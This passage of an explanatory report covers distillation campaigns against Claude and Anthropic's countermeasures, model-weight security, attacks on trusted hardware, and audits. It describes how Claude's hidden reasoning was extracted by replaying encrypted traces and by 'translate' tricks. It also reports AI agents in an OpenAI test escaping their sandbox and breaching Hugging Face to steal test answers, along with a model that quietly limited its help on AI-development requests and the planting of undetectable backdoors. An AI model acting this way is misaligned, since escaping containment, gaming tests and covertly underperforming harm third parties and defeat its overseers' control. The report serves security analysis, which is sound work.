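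The exchange totals overstate how much training data the developers collected, because not every exchange produced a new training example. Anthropic has not published the size of the difference. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model. It saved at least some of the replies for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building its training systems.

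Relaying the requests also harmed people who had never chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, some requests contained passwords and internal company documents, and one user it believes is linked to China's army uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Anthropic could report this only because it had read the requests, and Moonshot's customers could not tell which company was reading what they sent.

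### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Most of the campaigns tried to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. The simplest method bypasses the hidden trace by having Claude write out its reasoning in the ordinary reply, where encryption cannot protect it. Alibaba did this by attaching a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between text markers before it gave its answer.

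Moonshot and DeepSeek attacked the trace itself, using the encrypted reference to it that clients send back with their next message. According to Anthropic, the attack has three steps:

1. The attacker saves the encrypted reference from one of Claude's replies.
2. It opens a new session and includes the reference there, as if the conversation were continuing.
3. It tells Claude to turn the earlier reasoning back into text.

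An attacker does not need to break the encryption, because Anthropic's servers decrypt the reasoning for the model and the attacker can then prompt the model to repeat it. Other attackers asked Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into another language. A developer that Anthropic does not name sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick. Nearly all failed, and the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

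These details are the best evidence of intent. A security tester might try 12,000 tricks, but would have no reason to then collect reasoning in bulk. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered are independent evidence that the weakness was real.

Hiding the reasoning is a sensible but incomplete defence against distillation. It did not protect programming skills in Jiang's laboratory tests, and several of the campaigns targeted programming.

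### Anthropic's new defences

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had sharply reduced how much reasoning distillers could extract. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups the measures into controls on where reasoning can go, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for clients who keep trying.

The controls address the replay attack. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, explains that the API now checks whether a client has sent the encrypted reasoning back with exactly the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. Suppose a client receives encrypted reasoning about a tax problem, then replaces the original instructions with a request to print all earlier thoughts. The instructions no longer match, so the API returns an error. The client can instead choose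 to have the API delete the reasoning, and the request then goes through, but Claude has no access to its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees most distillation in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. On several recent models, only the account that produced a reasoning trace, or one linked to it, can reuse the trace. A distiller that loses an account therefore can't use its saved traces from a new, unlinked one. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a report on the announcement by the French technology site KultureGeek, adds that older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read traces from newer ones.

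None of this stops a client from asking for the reasoning in the ordinary answer, as Alibaba did. The classifiers are meant to stop this by checking for direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic had internal and external testers attack the classifiers, then closed the gaps they found.

Anthropic also combines signals from many accounts, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, to try to trace a network of accounts to one organisation. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. It may require users to verify their identity if their accounts show signs of reselling Claude or of operating from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Since 24 September, it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make attackers pay for failed attempts.

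### The results Anthropic claims

Anthropic says distillers now extract 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, and that its filters block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic describes the system as about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that on some days the remaining extraction was too small to measure.

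A fall this large is unlikely to be a measurement artifact, but the figure covers only what Anthropic can detect on its own platform. If an attacker found a method that the classifiers miss, traces obtained that way might not be counted. The figure also leaves out final answers, which a copier can still train on, and traffic that moved to other companies. Anthropic has already seen this with Zhipu, which first tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but found that the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

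Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other's changes, and it says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. The results come from a few weeks of use, which gave attackers little time to adapt.

### What honest clients pay

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would block 1,000 out of every million legitimate requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that Anthropic may also bill honest users for blocked requests.

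The check on encrypted reasoning creates work for developers, many of whom have good reasons to edit a conversation partway through. A program that works on a long task may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert a reminder or give the model a new tool. These edits now cause errors for affected accounts unless the developer uses one of Anthropic's alternatives to them or lets the API delete the reasoning. Anthropic warns that deleting the reasoning can considerably increase the number of tokens the model generates, which the client pays for, and recommends doing so only as a temporary fix.

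Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A company that cared only about short-term sales would have accepted that traffic, though protecting a model's future revenue is also a commercial motive.

Clients object most to countermeasures they cannot see. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would recognise requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The measure targeted AI development in general, not only distillation, and researchers complained that it could undermine honest work without their knowing. Within days, Anthropic told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and promised to make the safeguard visible. Google says it has defences that can reduce the performance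 of a model trained on Gemini's answers. It has not explained how they work, so honest clients cannot easily tell whether the defences make their own answers worse.

### Conversations for sale

Distillers can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations instead of querying the API themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that sit between users and Claude. Proxy services often save their customers' conversations without permission and sell them. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, since the service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own.

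Some of the users are legitimate customers. Variant gives the example of a customer who sells a record of their own chats, collected by a browser plugin. The account's traffic may not look suspicious, because its owner is using Claude for ordinary work. Summarising the reasoning makes these records less useful, and tying encrypted traces to accounts stops buyers from replaying them. But the answers are in plain text, and the provider can't take them back once a client has received them.

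The trade also complicates any lawsuit, because a seller may have broken Anthropic's terms without knowing what the buyer intended. Toner (2026) suggests in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. She treats this as an open legal question.

### Replies and counter-accusations

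China's government has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, nor did Zhipu to questions about Anthropic's October announcement. Their silence is not an admission, but it means outsiders have no detailed rebuttal to compare with Anthropic's account.

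Western critics have mostly accused the companies of hypocrisy. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, as Fortune (2026) reports. Music publishers are suing it for another $3 billion, and OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese developers' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and got no reply before publication. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model. Kimi's weights are public, however, so this did not require fake accounts.

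The charge of hypocrisy weakens the companies' moral case, but has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. The companies' interest in US policy matters more when judging their reports. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic's February report used the campaigns to defend those restrictions. Anthropic argued that China's rapid progress makes the restrictions look useless, but that this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the restrictions also limit distillation.

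The opposite argument is that distillation is a way around the chip restrictions, since sending queries takes no special chips and distillation appeals to developers because it gives them more ability for less computing. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes distillation as such a workaround. Both arguments depend on distillation having contributed a great deal to Chinese models, which cannot be established from counts of exchanges.

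### The response in Washington

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on the subject, according to Sokhansanj, a legal commentator. According to ASIS International's summary, Kratsios complained that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

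Both chambers of Congress held hearings that month. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a narrow campaign against distillation could backfire if it drew resources away from defending against other threats, such as hackers and dishonest employees. She favoured measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence between companies. She also warned that stricter controls would probably flag legitimate customers.

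By September, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had published recommendations for detecting and preventing distillation. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that efforts in Congress to sanction the companies involved had produced nothing official. According to KultureGeek, the government had also accused Moonshot of taking abilities from an Anthropic model for its Kimi K3. The companies whose models were under attack were still mostly responsible for stopping the campaigns.

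### How much the copies gained

The best way to measure the benefit would be to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results. Only the accused developers could do this with their own models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it published no figures with that statement.

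Toner sees strong evidence that distillation happens but weak evidence that it is important. She thinks it can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it cannot be used to steal a whole model and is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. A developer with no training process for a skill can improve enormously by collecting a little data from the best model, but most distillation is routine work, such as refining existing data, that several companies' models could do.

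Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate these effects. A US government centre that tests AI models judged it more capable at cyberattacks than any earlier model with public weights. Anthropic links that ability to Zhipu's copying of American models. But Zhipu also built its own hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws, and nobody outside the company can say how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the copied solutions.

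Laboratory experiments offer limited guidance on these campaigns because they used far fewer queries. The October benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave its attackers at most 10,000. At its peak rate, Alibaba's campaign would have sent that many in about five minutes, and over three months it sent some 15,000 times as many. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's reports, involved 150,000 exchanges, 15 times the benchmark's maximum. Unlike the benchmark's attackers, the developers in Anthropic's reports also concentrated on skills where Claude was ahead and adjusted their methods as they went.

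A copying campaign can also be cheap compared with what an AI company spends on computing. If each exchange cost five cents, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million. Anthropic spent almost a thousand times that on computing in 2025. At that price, a campaign would pay for itself if it saved a developer a few weeks of work on its next model, even if it didn't copy Claude closely.

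## Trust in the service provider: breaches, hardware tests and client audits

Isolation keeps a model secret only if nobody can take the weights from the machines behind the API. The owner relies on whoever runs those machines to keep thieves out and, if the machines are rented, to be honest. Clients have to trust the provider with their queries and usually cannot check which model answers them.

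### Routes to the weights that bypass the API

RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed security experts and staff at AI companies and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Two of them, extraction and distillation, use the model's answers. Nearly all the others go around the API:

- An intruder can exploit a software flaw, steal a password or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine.
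- An employee can take a bribe or give in to blackmail, and a spy can apply for a job.
- A supplier can pass on malicious code in a software library or tampered parts in a server.
- A visitor can plug in a device, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

A model owner who rents machines must also trust the cloud company's staff and suppliers. Another customer may run a program on the same processor and can sometimes infer the owner's secrets from the parts their programs share.

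Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, and some of the break-ins began outside the target's own systems. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. RAND warns that extra security on one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

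### RAND's five security levels

RAND also defined five security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
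| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network except for serving customers, eight independent layers |

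The hardware limit in SL4 works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the model sends out a million 4-kilobyte answers a day, or 4 gigabytes in total. If the hardware lets out no more than that, a thief would need 500 days to send out the weights, even if customers got no answers in the meantime. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

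They also disagreed about employee access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the owner cut access to a few dozen people at most, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical. SL2 does not protect against insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

The levels summarise expert opinion rather than measured break-in rates. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels, where some thought SL3's measures would stop everyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

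*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, a security level that by RAND's definitions should stop criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined government. Companies do plan to protect their model weights, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a common element of twelve companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

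A rival may also want to know how a company trains its models. That knowledge is harder to guard than a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can give away some methods in a brief conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes five matching security levels. RAND thinks most leading developers may already be taking the measures in the lower levels.

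### Known leaks

In 2024, RAND knew of one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer, so neither leak required a break-in at the company that owned the model.

Other cases may have gone unnoticed or unreported. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

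According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor, on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model, but this access did not give it the weights.

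### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for many organisations, so a break-in there could expose many owners' weights at once. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that in 2024 intruders got into the part of the site where users share AI apps and may have taken login secrets.

The intruders in July 2026 were AI agents. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release, with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in:

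1. They uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on Hugging Face's own machine. The machine read the files and returned their contents, including secret keys.
2. They used a second flaw in the same data-processing system to run their own commands.
3. They used stolen keys to move to other machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that one shared key had full administrator rights over several groups of machines because of an old configuration mistake.

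The agents got from the first machine to administrator access in less than 13 hours. They took credentials, private data and four private code repositories, but OpenAI lists no model weights among what they took from Hugging Face. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. In its later timeline, as summarised by noze, the company confirmed access to five datasets of test solutions and said the customer-facing models were unaffected.

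The agents were searching for test answers and had no reason to look for weights, so the outcome is weak evidence that private weights on the platform would have been safe from someone trying to steal them. Both accounts also come from companies involved in the incident, although OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

Both companies missed early warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. At Hugging Face, several systems raised signals that nobody connected in time. The agents also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator rights on a group of machines in its research environment. OpenAI then moved the research model's weights to restricted storage. An owner now has to protect its weights from its own models during testing,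 as well as from employees and outsiders.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment lets an owner or client use a machine without trusting the people who run it. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the operating system and the machine's staff see only scrambled data. Remote attestation then lets someone elsewhere check what is running:

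1. When the program starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of its code.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret attestation key, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. If they match, it sends its secret through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program.

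The secret might be a client's query or the key that decrypts an owner's weights. Both parties still have to trust the manufacturer, and they need to know that the program does not leak what they send. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology as the next step in protecting weights but did not consider it ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these environments. Each uses a small circuit board, called an interposer, that sits between the processor and a memory module.

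| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Protection it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM behaves like normal memory while the machine starts up and checks itself, then redirects the processor to addresses the attacker controls.

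WireTap and TEE.fail only watch the data going past. They work because the processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. An attacker who sees a scrambled pattern repeat knows that the value has repeated, and can gradually learn which pattern stands for which value. The researchers used this to recover a random number, k, that the processor uses when it signs a fingerprint. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the attacker also knows h, a number computed from the signed message. The attestation key d then follows from

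d = (s·k − h) / r,

with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime.

Someone with that key can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. Clients who check the signature would find it valid and send their secrets to a machine the attacker can read. TEE.fail also used forged attestations to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor's attestation.

These attacks require someone to open the server, so another cloud customer or a remote hacker cannot carry them out. The provider's own staff can, and they are the people the technology is supposed to protect against. Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Physical access helped attackers get past the protections on these server chips, although Juuti and colleagues had assumed it would not help against protected hardware.

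### Disguised weights on a device

The protected areas on phones and laptops are too small and slow to run a whole language model, so many proposed systems run only the light calculations there. They disguise the weights, send them to the ordinary graphics chip for the heavy matrix multiplications, and undo the effect of the disguise on the results. The device's owner can read everything the graphics chip receives.

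One disguise multiplies each column of a weight matrix by its own secret number and shuffles the columns. If the true columns are (2, 1) and (1, 3), multiplying the first by 5 and the second by 2, then swapping them, gives (2, 6) and (10, 5). Each column still points in its original direction. If the owner adapted its model from a public one with the columns (2, 1.1) and (0.9, 3), the attacker can match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction. Dividing the length of each disguised column by the length of its public match gives estimates of 4.90 and 2.02 for the secret multipliers, close to the true values.

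Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several published systems combine just four kinds of disguise, including these two. The other two add numbers to the weights, in a few scattered places or in a simple repeating structure. The systems often change the disguise to stop attackers from building up information, but the attack exploits these changes by comparing at least four disguised versions of the same weights to work out which parts belong to the disguise. It then corrects the remaining errors by training briefly on at most 1% of the original amount of task data.

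They tested the attack on four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| What the attacker starts from | Accuracy | Relative to the black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The public model only (black-box baseline) | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| Weights recovered from the disguise | About 90.5% | 1.45 |
| The true weights | 91.1% | 1.46 |

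The disguises therefore gave almost no protection. All three attackers had the same small amount of task data, so the gain over the baseline came from the recovered weights. The attack depends on finding the public model that the owner started from, and there is no such model if the owner trained from scratch.

The team also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together. It lowered the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as the baseline. But they tested it only against the existing attack and do not claim that it would resist one designed to break it. They also left out attacks on the protected hardware.

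The protection is also slow. In the prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds to run, of which the graphics chip spent about 5 on the calculations. Most of the rest was spent moving data in and out of the protected area and undoing the disguise.

### The client's side of the bargain

An ordinary API gives the provider the full text of every query and answer, along with any examples the client uploads for fine-tuning. Encryption in transit keeps out eavesdroppers but ends at the provider's servers. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that opting out of data retention does not keep the text from the provider, which still has to process it. The client cannot independently check that the provider deletes the text afterwards, and intruders who breach the servers before deletion can read it too.

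The provider can also change the model, add hidden instructions or refuse a request. After the July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

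A client that needs a hosted model can try to make its text unreadable to the provider. Kim and Kang use a secret table to replace every token with another, so the scrambled version of "Hello World" begins "Dear crazy". They then fine-tune the model through the API to work with the scrambled text. The client uses the same table to translate the answers back.

Four open models kept between 82% and 87% of their original average scores. One kept 93% when only 30% of the vocabulary was scrambled. Attempts to recover the original text got less than 0.22% of the scrambled tokens right, even when the attacker had the adapted model's weights. Those results cover only the attacks the researchers tried and are not a mathematical guarantee. The method also prevents the provider from reading fine-tuning examples, which could let a malicious client train away a model's refusals unnoticed.

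### Computing on encrypted queries

Cryptography can guarantee the privacy of a client's data. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt. Secure multiparty computation divides the work among servers that have agreed not to share what they see.

Suppose a client wants to multiply a secret 7 by a model's weight of 3. It splits 7 into 20 and −13 and sends one number to each of two servers. They return 60 and −39, and the client adds these to get 21. Neither server learns the 7, because the 20 was chosen at random. The servers can multiply by a known weight without exchanging any messages, but other steps in a neural network, such as setting negative numbers to zero, require them to exchange many.

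A language model repeats such steps a huge number of times. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model across three servers and needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Researchers have since worked on faster methods, but Kim and Kang (2026) still describe the delays as substantial. These methods also need the provider's cooperation, because a client cannot add them to an ordinary API.

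### Private clouds that clients can check

Trusted execution environments are much faster because the processor decrypts the query before the model works on it. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than about 7%. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data to and from the chip, so it almost disappeared for large models and long texts.

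Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses attestation to protect requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it, and accepts only those running software that Apple has published for outside inspection. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after answering and to prevent its staff from logging in to view it.

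This lets outsiders check much more than a privacy policy does. But Apple both designs the chips and runs the servers, so clients still depend on a single company. When the provider and the chipmaker are different companies, clients have to trust that the provider won't open the server and attach an interposer.

### Is this the advertised model?

A provider that hosts an open model has a financial reason to serve a reduced version of it. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, for example, halves the memory a model needs, though it can change the answers. Clients who pay for the full version may not notice.

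Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a way to check whether an API is running the published model. The auditor runs the published weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to the API, and compares the two sets of answers. The test calculates D with the same formula as Liu, Guo and Dong's detector for copiers, but uses answers instead of queries. D is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. Two answers count as more similar when more of their characters match at the same positions. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various changes to the model.

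In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, counting each model at each provider as one endpoint. Eleven gave answers that did not match those produced by Meta's weights. If the test wrongly flagged one matching endpoint in 20, chance would explain only one or two of the eleven. The mismatches do not prove fraud, because a software bug or a different setting could also change the answers.

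A dishonest provider could be harder to catch if it used the cheaper model for only some queries. Doing so for a fifth of them would shrink D to a twenty-fifth of its value, because D depends on the square of the difference between the two sets of answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several auditing methods against this tactic. They also considered a provider that recognises test questions and answers those with the genuine model. They found that methods based on text alone did poorly against subtle or deliberately evasive substitution. Token probabilities worked better, but many APIs do not return them.

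Cai and colleagues suggested trusted execution environments as a remedy, since a processor can attest to a fingerprint of the weights as well as the code. Without attestation, closed models are much harder for clients to check, because they have no trusted copy to compare with. Clients can look for changes over time, as Finlayson and colleagues did with logits, but cannot tell whether the model was the advertised one to begin with. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude. Those customers would have had no straightforward way to find out.

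### Backdoors that no number of queries will find

Even if a client verifies that a model is the advertised one, it may be unsafe, because whoever trained it may have planted a backdoor, a hidden way to make it give a wrong answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be found through queries, assuming that standard cryptography is secure.

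The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a step that checks the input for a valid signature, which could be hidden in the last digits of an image's pixel values, for example. If there is one, the model changes its answer; otherwise it behaves normally. To find the backdoor by querying, an auditor would have to forge a signature. If a random guess had a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of working, an auditor who sent a billion queries a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it.

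An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor for a simpler type of model that even the weights do not reveal. The model multiplies the input x by a matrix of random numbers and turns each result into a feature of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a row of the matrix and b is another random number. The trainer secretly chooses the rows so that, for a hidden pattern k, g·k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine half a turn, which reverses its sign. A feature of cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81, for example, becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. With every feature reversed, the classifier's answer flips too. Telling the chosen rows from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

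Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. They compared the weights and answers of models with and without it and found no evidence of a detectable difference. They showed that the attack is practical to build, but the claim that nobody can detect it still depends on the proof and its assumptions. The method applies to a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot.

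### Auditors and the owner's secrets

Most faults that auditors look for are not hidden with cryptography, and access to the weights makes them easier to find. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone are not enough for a thorough audit. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it to find abilities that its normal responses don't reveal. Owners try to deny attackers these same advantages. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information about the training data and development process, which queries cannot reliably reveal.

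Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside testers, which they believe correspond to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
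| AL3 | Full, including gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A decision about release that depends on the tests |

They also want testers to have more time. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the research group Apollo and the UK government's AI institute each had less than a week to test it.

Owners have reasons to object. Testers could leak a way around the safeguards or use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. They could use token probabilities to work out details of the architecture, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. A tester who works for several companies might pass on knowledge without meaning to. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may have no experience of it. Contractor access exposed Mythos Preview, so the concern about outsiders is realistic.

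Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. Under the definition used by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026), outside evaluations can cover a model's security as well as its abilities, so they could also check some of the protections that isolation depends on.

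Trusted execution environments might eventually let a tester audit a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to its owner. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them for large models.
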